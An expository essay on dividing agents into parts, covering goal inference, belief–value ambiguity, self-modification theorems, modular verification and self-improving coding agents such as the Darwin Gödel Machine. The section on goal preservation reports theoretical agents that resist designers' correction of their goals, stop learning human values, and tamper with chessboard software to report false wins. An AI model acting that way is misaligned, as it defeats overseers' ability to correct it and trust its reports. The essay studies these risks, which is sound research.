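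Agreement between runs does not prove that a method has found real parts, either. Transcoders, separate networks trained to imitate a layer using a few active units at a time, score 0.81 on the same scale with their usual training. But the number of units they use grows roughly in line with the number available, and many units in the smaller of two transcoders reappear as several narrower ones in the larger. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 components (counting only those above a minimum frequency) whether it had half or four times the original number available. So transcoders agree better than VPD across starting points but worse across sizes. Rerunning one method with new random numbers is also a weak form of Wimsatt's robustness test, because every run shares the method's assumptions.

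Different methods look for slightly different things. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a method that reconstructs gradients rather than weights. Gradients measure how small changes to the weights would change the output. VPD looks for the components that the final output needs, and Cao and colleagues' method looks for those that reproduce a single table of weights. Their results can differ without any of them being wrong, much as a company can be divided into departments or into product teams.

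The starting point seems to matter less when the question is narrow. For the two lines of Python code in the four-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey found strong agreement between two runs, especially in what the components read. They also decomposed each line separately. Of the 77 components they found by decomposing the lines together, 69 had a strong match in the separate searches: 18 only for "numpy", 19 only for "pandas" and 32 for both.

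Asking the narrow question yields components that describe only how the network handles inputs like the chosen ones. When Vigouroux and Sharkey left ordinary text out of the search, the components they found reproduced the two completions correctly, but removing any of them disrupted the model on unrelated text. The chosen inputs had given no evidence of what else those components affected.

The components of a trained network therefore depend more on the investigator's choices than the rooms of Simon's building do. Once an investigator has picked ε, the exchange rates determine the rooms. For the language model, the investigator has to choose the inputs, the penalties and the test of importance, and different runs may still produce different components. The components are still not arbitrary, because deleting or rewiring them can have the predicted effect.

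A software agent that edits its own code can start from its source files. If the household robot's planner were a trained network, the robot would have to search for the planner's parts, perhaps using recordings from the ground floor. A component that it found useless there could be the one that keeps the robot from driving down the stairs.

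## Separating an agent's goals from its beliefs and its planning

People most often divide an agent into what it wants, what it believes and how it works out what to do. The household robot's designers gave it an evaluator that holds its goals, a perception unit and memory that supply its beliefs, and a planner that turns both into actions. A trained network doesn't have parts labelled this way, but people still ask what its goals are because they want to know what it would do if it knew more or planned better.

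*Decomposing Agency*, a post about the ways in which people might assemble agents from parts, counts four parts:

- Goals are what the agent is trying to achieve, such as having a cup of tea.
- Implementation capacity is the ability to act, for instance with hands and legs.
- Situational awareness is an understanding of whatever matters to the goals, such as where the kettle is.
- Planning capacity is the ability to choose actions that further the goals in that situation.

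According to the post, every effective agent has all four in some form, but in a particular agent they may be an "intertwined mess". It calls the parts separable in the sense that someone could build an agent that keeps them apart. Some human arrangements come close. The executor of a will plans and acts to achieve the goals of a person who has died. A doctor may supply the diagnosis and the plan, while the patient supplies the goal and takes the pills.

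In these examples, though, each helper is a whole person with all four parts. The examples show that one person can plan for another's goals, as a householder does when working out how a burglar would get in, but not that anyone could take the planning out of a brain without also taking the goals. The post mentions that developers who train a strong general-purpose planner might give it goals by accident. A commenter noted that agents also make plans to find things out, which ties their awareness to their goals. If nothing in the robot's evaluator depends on what is under the beds, the robot will never look there, and its memory will lack information that an owner with different goals might want.

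### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could recover the division from behaviour. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The policy π specifies what the agent does in every state. Their planner covers everything between the reward and the action, including biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the agent's behaviour if

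p(R) = π

Suppose the robot always turns left at a junction. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | Turn | Turn after someone installs a rational planner |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Rational (picks the highest reward) | 1 | 0 | left | left |
| Anti-rational (picks the lowest reward) | −1 | 0 | left | right |
| Indifferent (picks left whatever the reward) | 0 | 0 | left | either |

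The robot behaves identically in all three cases until someone replaces its planner. An engineer who wants to replace the planner therefore needs to know which pair is correct, but cannot work this out from the robot's turns.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their one-line proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the same policy. If a reward function at the junction can only make left better, right better or the two equal, a planner chooses a turn for each of three cases. There are therefore 2³ = 8 planners and 3 × 8 = 24 pairs of planner and reward. Twelve pairs produce a left turn, four for each kind of reward. An observer who began by considering all 24 pairs equally likely would still consider the three kinds of reward equally likely after seeing the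 robot turn left.

Watching the agent for longer does not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. This ambiguity is more serious than others about rewards, because the observer could be wrong about everything. Doubling every reward, by contrast, changes no preference, and an observer can often find out how an agent ranks options it has not yet faced by putting it in new environments. Citing an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever a helper does for an agent with an unknown reward, there is some reward function under which the helper's loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

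This result also applies to Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, which involves changing the world and checking whether the agent adapts. A mouse that always goes where the cheese is likely to be could want cheese and plan well, or hate cheese and plan perversely. The test selects the first description because Kenton and colleagues assume that agents choose the best rule available to them.

### Why the simplest explanation is not the intended one

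Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by picking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Suppose the shortest program for the robot's whole policy has 10,000 characters. A program for a compatible planner and reward needs only a few more characters, to run the planner on the reward, before it produces that policy too, so it can't be much shorter than 10,000 characters.

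But three useless pairs come close to that minimum. The first has a planner that contains the policy and ignores the reward, which is always zero. The second has a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy would do and 0 to everything else. The third negates that reward function and has a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Each needs only the program for the policy and a few extra characters, so the intended pair can be at most trivially simpler.

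Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair for human beings is considerably longer. It would have to include the exact size of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. People's judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures, and their judgments of their own values can vary with the order of the questions. A description that matched these judgments would have to contain information that behaviour alone does not supply.

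The conjecture is less plausible for the household robot, whose actual evaluator and planner may be the shortest program for its behaviour. Even then, simplicity does not identify them, because every pair (p, R) has a mirror image (−p, −R), in which −p treats each reward as its opposite. The two minus signs cancel, so the mirror image produces the same behaviour with a barely longer program. Saying that the robot likes tidiness and acts on it is therefore about as simple as saying that it hates tidiness and always acts against that preference.

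Armstrong and Mindermann considered several solutions. Someone could choose a programming language in which the intended pair has a very short description, but that would assume the answer. Counting running time as well as length would not penalise the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity also favours the indifferent planner, since its reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the one that picks the highest immediate reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three useless pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in half of the states and another in the rest.

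A more promising approach is to look inside the agent. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a hand that loses only if he has two particular cards. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. She calls either way, but one program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. An engineer who could read the program could tell which goal Alice had, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents it. In a trained network, finding out what an internal signal represents is much of the work.

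Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that observers need normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. Even a very weak one, such as that agents usually get some of what they want, rules out the tidiness-hating robot, so I don't think the result makes finding goals hopeless, and neither did they. The difficult cases are the ones on which sensible people differ, such as whether a robot that leaves one blue cup on the floor every evening has a gap in its goals or is making a mistake in its planning.

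### Splitting preferences into beliefs and values

Beliefs and goals can be hard to separate even in an agent whose preferences are consistent. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) sets out a theory that Richard Jeffrey proposed and Ethan Bolker axiomatized. Unlike most theories of choice, it has no outcomes whose value is independent of what the agent believes. How much someone wants a swim with friends depends on how likely they think they are to get cramp, and how bad the cramp would be depends on how likely they think they are to drown. Every proposition has a probability P and a utility U, and its utility is the average of the utilities of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

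Bolker proved that preferences of this kind do not determine P and U. If the scale gives utility 0 to a proposition that is certain to be true, the same preferences also fit

new P = P × (1 + cU)

new U = aU ÷ (1 + cU)

for any positive a, and any c that keeps 1 + cU above zero for every proposition.

Demski gives an example in *Probability is real and value is complex*, a post that credits the idea behind it to Garrabrant and Vladimir Nesov. A traveller may take the left or the right path and is unsure which world this is. In one world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In the other, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. The table applies Bolker's formulas with a = 1 and c = −0.5:

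| | P | U | New P | New U |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Left path, city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Right path, bandits | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Left path, swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right path, village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |
| Left path overall | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.29 |
| Right path overall | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5625 | −0.22 |

Under both descriptions, the traveller ranks the four destinations in the same order and goes left, but the traveller's beliefs differ. In the first, the probability of each world does not depend on which path the traveller takes. In the second, the world with the city has a probability of 2/7 if the traveller goes left and 2/3 if the traveller goes right.

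As with the robot's planner, replacing one part reveals the difference. Suppose an engineer installs the belief that the world with the city has a probability of 0.3 whichever path the traveller takes, without changing the four destinations' utilities. With the original utilities, left is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05 and right is worth 0.05, so the traveller now goes right. With the new utilities, left is worth 0.32 and right 0.27, so the traveller still goes left.

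One commenter on Demski's post objected that someone who considers the two worlds equally likely, whatever the path, has beliefs that rule out the second description. That is correct, but it relies on evidence about the traveller's beliefs that does not come from preferences. Leonard Savage's better-known theory gets a unique answer by requiring preferences about every gamble, even impossible ones such as a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* recommends Jeffrey's framework for embedded agents, and one participant in the discussion of it mentions direct comparisons of probability as another way to get uniqueness. Broome notes an exception within Jeffrey's theory. If utilities have no upper or lower limit, c has to be 0 and the probabilities are fixed.

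The ambiguity therefore limits what we can learn from preferences alone. If the robot stores its probabilities in one file and its scores in another, an engineer can read them. But if a network computes only how attractive each plan is, there may be no fact about which of the two descriptions is right.

### The argument that an agent will keep its goals

In 2008, Omohundro argued that sufficiently intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals. The argument has roughly these steps:

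1. The agent chooses among its options, including changes to itself, by comparing their expected results.
2. It compares the results using the goal it has now.
3. It correctly predicts how a change of goal would affect what it does later.
4. A later self with a different goal would usually achieve less of the present goal than a later self with the same one.
5. Changing its goal therefore usually looks worse to the agent than keeping it, so it keeps it.

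The fourth step has exceptions. If the owner intends to scrap any robot that cares about tidiness, the robot might get more tidying done by acquiring another goal that also involves tidying. The step also assumes that the goal is separable, because it compares two later selves that differ in what they pursue. If the robot is a single network in which the same weights store its routes and its standards of tidiness, improving the routes may also shift the standards a little, and the argument leaves open how much change the robot would accept. The second step requires only that the present robot can score possible futures in some way.

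Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) stated the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their models, each action has one part that affects the world and another that modifies the agent. In the policy model, the second part selects the policy that the agent will follow at the next step. In the utility model, it selects the next utility function, and the agent then follows a policy suited to that function. They let the agent make any change at any time so that a guarantee would also cover agents with less power to modify themselves.

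They compared three kinds of agent. Suppose the robot scores 0.6 a day by tidying and weights each day nine tenths as much as the day before, so tidying for ever is worth 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 6. Suppose it could instead tidy today and rewrite its evaluator to return 1 whatever happens, and that it would then stop tidying.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects to follow | Value of keeping the evaluator | Value of rewriting it |
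|--|--|--|--|--|
| Hedonistic | its future evaluator | its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present evaluator | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present evaluator | its future policy | 6 | 0.6 |

Everitt and colleagues proved one theorem each about hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal, even if the agent correctly predicts its later actions. An ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it modifies itself, and may ruin itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will score as well on the original utility function as the first policy would have. It may still modify itself, for example to run faster. Hibbard had shown earlier that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, but that is also true of the ignorant agent.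 The new theorem covers all the optimal policies of a realistic agent.

The guarantee holds only in situations that the agent reaches, and it depends on strong assumptions. The agent must know what each modification does and must always find the best action. Its observations must not depend on its modifications, which excludes the case of the owner who scraps robots because of their goals.

An agent that keeps its goal may also fail to do what its designers wanted. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that discovers a command for setting its own utility to 1. A realistic program will not use the command, because its later self would have no reason to win. But it might tamper with the chessboard software so that it reports wins, since the program's utility depends on those reports. A realistic agent will also resist designers who try to correct a badly specified goal. If its utility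 function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, it may prefer to stop learning.

In the utility model, the agent can replace only its utility function, so the model assumes a separable goal. Everitt and colleagues show that this restricts the agent less than it seems to, because any policy is optimal for a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action agrees with the policy and 0 when it does not. Armstrong and Mindermann used the same construction for one of their useless pairs. Any change in behaviour can therefore count as a change of goal, and the theorem for realistic agents covers both kinds of change. The theorem still requires the original utility function, which the agent uses to judge every later policy.

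### Agents that plan imperfectly

No real robot always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to the guarantee when an agent falls slightly short. They considered four kinds of agent:

| Imperfection | Can the possible loss grow through self-modification? |
|--|--|
| It chooses actions that are slightly worse than the best | Yes, exponentially, up to the maximum |
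| Its utility function is slightly wrong | No |
| Its beliefs about the environment are slightly wrong | No |
| It gives too little weight to the future | No |

The growth in the first case comes from discounting. Let γ be the weight that each step has relative to the one before, and let ε be the most that the agent's choices can cost it, as valued at the start. A loss of δ that begins at step t has a value of only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. The agent may therefore accept a change that leads to any loss up to

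δ = ε ÷ γᵗ⁻¹

or up to 1 ÷ (1 − γ), the most it could ever lose, if that is smaller. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 at the first step, 0.29 at step 11, 2.4 at step 31 and the full 10 from step 45. A robot with these numbers could install a planner that works well for six weeks and then stops tidying altogether, and by its own reckoning it would have made only a small mistake.

These limits apply to averages, so the robot can do badly much sooner in rare cases. If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening on the first day, the robot can adopt a policy that fails completely from the second day onwards whenever the event occurs. The failure loses 9, but the expected loss is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, within the permitted 0.1.

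The other three kinds of agent still choose perfectly by their own standards. A robot that slightly undervalues blue cups will reject any change that would make it do worse by its own standard, so its error stays the same size, though it need not be small. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the utility function can reduce utility by up to 0.2 out of 10, while beliefs that are off by 0.01 at each step can reduce it by up to about 1.65.

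Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case and do not claim that most imperfect agents would deteriorate this way. The contrast with agents that cannot modify themselves also depends on the generous assumption that those agents' choices lose at most ε from any situation they reach. Without that assumption, a fixed program could also contain an instruction to stop tidying after six weeks. Someone who really cares less about later days has lost only 0.1. The result matters if people care about the distant future and use discounting only to make the calculation manageable, which Tětek and colleagues think is more likely.

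The robot might do better if it knew that its planning was unreliable and was therefore reluctant to change itself. Tětek and colleagues point out that its reasoning about this would be subject to the same errors, and leave open whether a different model of imperfect reasoning would give a better result.

Their classification assumes that each error belongs to a particular part: the utility function, the beliefs, the discounting or the choice of actions. The predicted harm depends on which part that is. If the robot leaves the blue cup on the floor because its evaluator undervalues blue cups, the theorems limit the harm to a constant amount. If its planner overlooks the cup, the same robot might later accept a planner that overlooks everything. Both explanations fit its behaviour so far, so its owner would have to examine or test its parts to find out which forecast applies.

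## Changing one part of oneself at a time

A robot that examined all its parts before every change would have little time left for tidying, so it would rather examine only the part it plans to replace. Whether that is enough depends on what it knows about how that part interacts with the rest.

Suppose the household robot is considering a new planner. To approve it without re-examining the perception unit, the memory and the evaluator, the robot needs to know three things:

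1. What the present planner promises the other parts, such as a plan within two seconds that never drives over a listed object.
2. What the planner relies on, such as positions in the memory that are correct to within 10 centimetres.
3. That the planner and the other parts affect each other only in ways that these promises cover.

The robot can then accept any planner that guarantees at least as much and requires no more. A planner that takes one second and tolerates errors of 20 centimetres qualifies. If a planner takes one second but needs positions correct to within 5 centimetres, the robot has to check that the memory is accurate enough before installing it.

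The third item is the hardest to know, because it concerns everything the promises leave out. A planner can meet every promise about its plans and still slow down the perception program by overheating a chip they share. Engineers often deal with this by isolating the parts, for instance by giving the planner its own chip.

### Promises that depend on each other

Assume-guarantee reasoning is an exact version of this idea. Computer scientists developed it in the early 1980s to check programs whose parts run at the same time. The notation

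⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩

means that part M satisfies the guarantee G whenever its surroundings satisfy the assumption A. Let A be that listed positions are correct to within 10 centimetres, and let G be that the robot never drives over a listed object. The simplest rule is:

If ⟨anything⟩ memory ⟨A⟩ and ⟨A⟩ planner ⟨G⟩, then the memory and the planner together satisfy G.

An engineer proves the statement about each part, memory or planner, without looking inside the other. After replacing the planner, the engineer has to redo only the planner's proof. Checking the parts separately also saves work the first time. If each part has 1,000 possible states, the two together can have up to a million, while separate checks deal with roughly 2,000.

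The rule works because the memory's promise has no conditions. Suppose instead that the memory can record accurate positions only if the robot drives slowly enough for the camera images to be sharp. Let B be that the robot drives slowly, and suppose that the planner can promise B only if the positions are accurate. We then have

⟨B⟩ memory ⟨A⟩ and ⟨A⟩ planner ⟨B⟩

The two guarantees do not imply that A and B both hold. Each part's guarantee applies only if the other part does its job, so a robot that moves fast with a wrong map violates neither.

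Engineers can repair the argument by applying it one time step at a time. Suppose each part's promise holds at the next step as long as the other's has held at every step so far. If the robot starts at rest with a correct map, both promises hold at the start, so they also hold at step 1, then at step 2, and so on.

This repair works for promises that something bad will never happen, but not for promises that something good eventually will. For example, the planner might promise to send the robot to the charger once the memory lists the charger's position, while the memory promises to list that position once the robot has visited the charger. Each part waits for the other, and the battery runs down without either part breaking its promise. To rule this out, an engineer has to show that one of the parts will act first.

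Assume-guarantee reasoning also covers only the properties that the parts guarantee. It can show that a robot with a new planner will still avoid the cups, but not that it will tidy more than before. The robot has to compare scores to find that out.

### Two changes and four robots

Suppose the robot scores 10 for a day's tidying and could install a new planner, a new memory or both. The new planner needs exact positions, which only the new memory stores. Storing them leaves room for fewer objects, which makes the old planner less useful.

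| | Old memory | New memory |
|--|--|--|
| Old planner | 10 | 8 |
| New planner | 7 | 15 |

When a robot tests one part at a time, its score falls to 7 with the new planner and to 8 with the new memory. It rejects both, so it never tests the design that combines them, which scores 15.

With another pair of parts, the opposite can happen. Each of these new parts improves the robot, but together they overload its chip:

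| | Old memory | New memory |
|--|--|--|
| Old planner | 10 | 13 |
| New planner | 12 | 6 |

Both parts pass when tested separately, but if the robot installs both for that reason, its score drops to 6. It can avoid this by testing again after each installation. Once it has the new memory and scores 13, it will find that the new planner lowers its score. Retesting doesn't help with the first pair, because the robot rejects whichever part it tries first.

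The interaction effect is the amount by which the result of making both changes differs from the sum of their separate results:

I = (both − neither) − [(planner only − neither) + (memory only − neither)]

which simplifies to both − planner only − memory only + neither. For the first pair, I = 15 − 7 − 8 + 10 = +10. For the second, I = 6 − 12 − 13 + 10 = −9.

Rearranging the formula gives the condition for trusting a test of one part:

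effect of the planner with the new memory = effect of the planner with the old memory + I

If I is zero, the new planner has the same effect with either memory, so the robot can judge it without knowing which memory it will have. Whether the planner helps or harms also stays the same if I is smaller in size than the planner's own effect. In both examples I is larger, so the planner's effect changes from −3 to +7 in one and from +2 to −7 in the other. With more than two parts, the robot also has to consider interactions among three or more of them, which tests of pairs can miss, as with the staircase lamp.

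### The cost of testing combinations

Instead of trusting such verdicts, an agent can test whole designs. A robot with ten parts and three versions of each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible designs. Only 10 × 2 = 20 of them differ from its present design in exactly one part, and 45 × 4 = 180 differ in exactly two. If each test takes a day, the robot can try all the single changes in 20 days and all the single and double changes in 200 days. Trying every design would take about 162 years.

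Researchers can test every combination of an agent's parts when there are only a few. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) covers all eight combinations of three tools for an agent that translates mathematics into the language of a proof checker. With more parts, researchers can test a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a planned experiment on five extensions for a coding agent, including a to-do list and a gate that controls permissions. The researchers will test 16 of the 32 combinations, just enough to estimate one average, five single effects and ten pairwise interactions, provided that larger interactions are negligible. An earlier study of configurable software, cited in the paper, found that pairwise interactions were the most common kind.

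Interactions between components in real agents can be large enough to reverse the verdict on a change. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) reports tests of revisions to software agents, with each revision's components tested separately and together. One agent scored 69.9 before its revision, 69.1 with one component, 68.0 with the other and 72.6 with both, an interaction effect of +5.4. In six of eight cases, the complete revision beat each component on its own. In the other two, one component alone did slightly better than the complete revision, by 34.4 to 32.6 and by 37.2 to 36.9. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but a robot testing its own parts would face the same problem.

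### When the self-model puts a boundary in the wrong place

A robot that evaluates its parts separately relies on its self-model to identify those parts and what each one does. Suppose its planner contains a routine that slows the robot down when the battery is low, but the self-model attributes this function to the wheel controllers. The robot tests a new planner, which lacks the routine, against every requirement that the self-model lists for planners. The new planner passes, so the robot installs it, no longer slows down when the battery is low, and runs out of power. If the robot then tries to repair the wheel controllers, it will find nothing wrong with them.

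An agent that is unsure where the boundary between its parts lies has a reason to draw the parts too large. If the robot's self-model treats the planner and the memory as one part, the robot re-examines both whenever it changes either, which wastes time but is safe. If the self-model separates parts that depend on each other, the robot may approve a harmful change.

The robot could look for such errors in several ways. It could build a second planner from the self-model's description alone and install it. If the description is complete, the robot should behave as before, but here it would stop slowing down when the battery was low. It could also disturb one part, for example by making the planner do twice as much work, and check whether any supposedly unrelated part changes. Or it could run all four tests on a pair of parts that the self-model lists as independent. An interaction effect well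 away from zero would mean the self-model is missing a connection.

Four-way tests have to be repeated more times, because random variation affects an interaction more than a single effect. If each score has a standard error of 1 point, the difference between two scores has a standard error of √2 ≈ 1.4 points, and an interaction, which combines four scores, has a standard error of √4 = 2 points. To estimate the interaction as precisely as the single effect, the robot has to test each design twice as many times. A result near zero is also only weak evidence that two parts are independent, since they may interact only in situations that never arose during the tests.

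A robot with one body takes a risk each time it experiments on itself, but a software agent can experiment on a copy. Researchers have built several software agents that do this.

### What coding agents are made of

The clearest examples are coding agents, which use a language model to write and repair programs. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven of them. They describe an agent as a model plus a harness, which is all the software that connects the model to the world, and they divide the harness into seven subsystems. The smallest harness they studied, Mini-SWE-Agent, has only about 100 lines:

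| Subsystem | What it does | Version in Mini-SWE-Agent |
|--|--|--|
| Agent loop | Alternates between asking the model and carrying out its actions | A simple loop |
| Model integration | Writes the prompt and communicates with the model | One call and one template |
| Tools | Let the model act, above all by editing files | One tool, for running commands |
| Memory and context | Selects what the model sees of past work | The entire history |
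| Safety and permissions | Decides which actions may run | Limits on cost and steps |
| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates other agents | None |
| Extensibility | Lets users add features | Any object with the right methods can replace a part |

At the other extreme, Claude Code has 43 tools. Some boundaries between parts are firm enough that people can replace one whole system with another. OpenHands, for instance, can hand its work to Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI. Other boundaries are less firm, and Barbaste and colleagues note that several subsystems share the saved records of a session, much as the household robot's units share its memory.

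A harness is already divided into files, but the seven subsystems depend partly on how Barbaste and colleagues sorted the files. *Beyond the Model* (2026) divides the same kind of software into 12 modules. In *Agentic Design Patterns* (2026), Dao, Lam and colleagues start from systems theory instead of source code and identify five subsystems: reasoning, perception, action, learning and communication with other agents. Their division may help someone think about what an agent has to do, but it is less useful for replacing parts. In a coding agent, the same language model does most of the reasoning and also interprets what the agent reads, so replacing either the reasoning or the perception subsystem affects the other.

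### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let coding agents rewrite their own harnesses. The name alludes to Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, which describes a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead of proofs. It starts with one agent, which has a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats these steps 80 times:

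1. Pick an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have that agent study records of its own test runs, propose one new feature and write it into a copy of its code.
3. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents added tools for viewing selected lines of a file, and began to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. They could change any of their own code, including prompts, tools and the order of steps, but not the language model, the archive or the rule for picking parents.

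Testing copies turned out to be essential, because only 51.3 per cent of the new agents on SWE-bench could still do basic code editing. At that rate, an agent that installed every change directly in itself would keep this ability through three changes in a row only about 13 per cent of the time. Live-SWE-agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same line of research, is riskier because it changes its tools while it works on a task.

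Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one feature removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here are for a set of 50 tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|--|--|--|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Uses the original agent to make every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

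Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the differences there are probably not just luck. The results also suggest one way around the problem in the robot's first table. On the path to the best SWE-bench agent, two agents scored lower than their parents. A system that always built on its best agent would have abandoned that path, but the archive let the search continue from the weaker agents without testing every combination of changes.

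### Better evidence about which changes to make

If a change that lowers an agent's score can lead to later gains, the agent's current score may be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) tested this by comparing agents with the best of their descendants. The scores that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses correlated with the descendants' later success at only 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. An estimate that pools the results of an agent's descendants so far had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63.

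Wang and colleagues used this estimate to choose which agents to modify. Their system improved from 40 to 56.7 per cent on the 60 tasks, compared with 53.3 per cent for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0 per cent for SICA, an earlier agent that, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), edits its entire codebase. These scores correspond to 34, 32 and 30 tasks solved, so the evidence that the new system finds better agents is weaker than the evidence about correlations. The saving in computation is clearer, at 517 processor-hours against 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), SICA's developers reported a rise from 17 to 53 per cent, but on a different selection of tasks.

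In these systems, an agent decides what to change by studying a single failure. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, added two kinds of comparison. An agent can compare its own attempts at different tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another line of descent. With both, the score on 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent. They also tested each comparison without the other, and ran Wang and colleagues' system, which has neither:

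| | No comparison between agents | Comparison between agents |
|--|--|--|
| No comparison between tasks | 77.9% | 79.7% |
| Comparison between tasks | 74.6% | 93.2% |

The interaction effect is 93.2 − 74.6 − 79.7 + 77.9 = +16.8 points. Someone who tested the two additions separately would have rejected comparison between tasks and seen little benefit in comparison between agents. The figure is rough, because Wang and colleagues' system also picks its test tasks slightly differently and Liu and colleagues could run only a few repeated searches. The interaction is still a problem for Liu and colleagues' theoretical argument, which assumes that each setting of an agent is right or wrong regardless of the others. They list this assumption among the paper's limitations.

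### Changing the part that makes the changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed, handwritten procedure for turning test records into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable too. Each of their agents is a single program that contains a task agent, which carries out the tasks, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The language model, the tasks and the scoring remain fixed, as does the rule for picking parents in the main experiments.

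On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the original, improving from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent. The two systems differed more at predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, a task that doesn't involve programming. The new system's accuracy on test papers rose from 0 to 71 per cent, while the original stayed at 0. The new system also stayed at 0 when the researchers kept the meta agent fixed. A version of the original that people had adapted to the task by hand reached 59 per cent, and the difference between it and the new system could be due to chance. The starting score of 0 is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the early improvement came from fixing an interface.

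Zhang and colleagues then moved evolved agents to a new job, grading solutions to mathematics problems. They kept the meta agent fixed, had it produce new task agents for 50 rounds and measured the improvement:

| | Original meta agent | Evolved meta agent |
|--|--|--|
| Original task agent | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Evolved task agent | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The interaction effect is 0.63 − 0.62 − 0.10 + 0.00 = −0.09, which is small next to the meta agent's effect of 0.62. Testing each part separately would have correctly shown here that the meta agent was the part worth keeping. Each figure is a median of five runs, and the 0.10 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.56.

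Some of the evolved agents also began to keep records that could form part of a self-model. One wrote a program to track its scores and created a memory of what had worked. In one entry, it noted that its accuracy on the conference papers had fallen from 61 to 52 per cent and blamed an earlier change for overcorrecting. It then used this diagnosis to write its next change. Such a record can be wrong, but it gives the agent a claim about itself to test.

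### Predicting what a change will break

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of testing a routine step. The system stores seven types of part in separate files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, the tools themselves, middleware (code that runs between the other parts), skills, sub-agent settings, and long-term memory. When an agent edits a file, it must record which tasks the edit should fix and which it might break. The next round of tests checks both predictions, and the system undoes edits that fail.

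Over ten rounds, the score on 89 command-line tasks rose from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent. The agent reliably predicted what an edit would fix, but largely failed to predict what it would break. This could happen if the agent's self-model is missing some of the connections between its parts. An agent that edits a tool to fix a failure knows that the two are connected, but it cannot predict a harmful side effect that occurs through a connection it doesn't know about.

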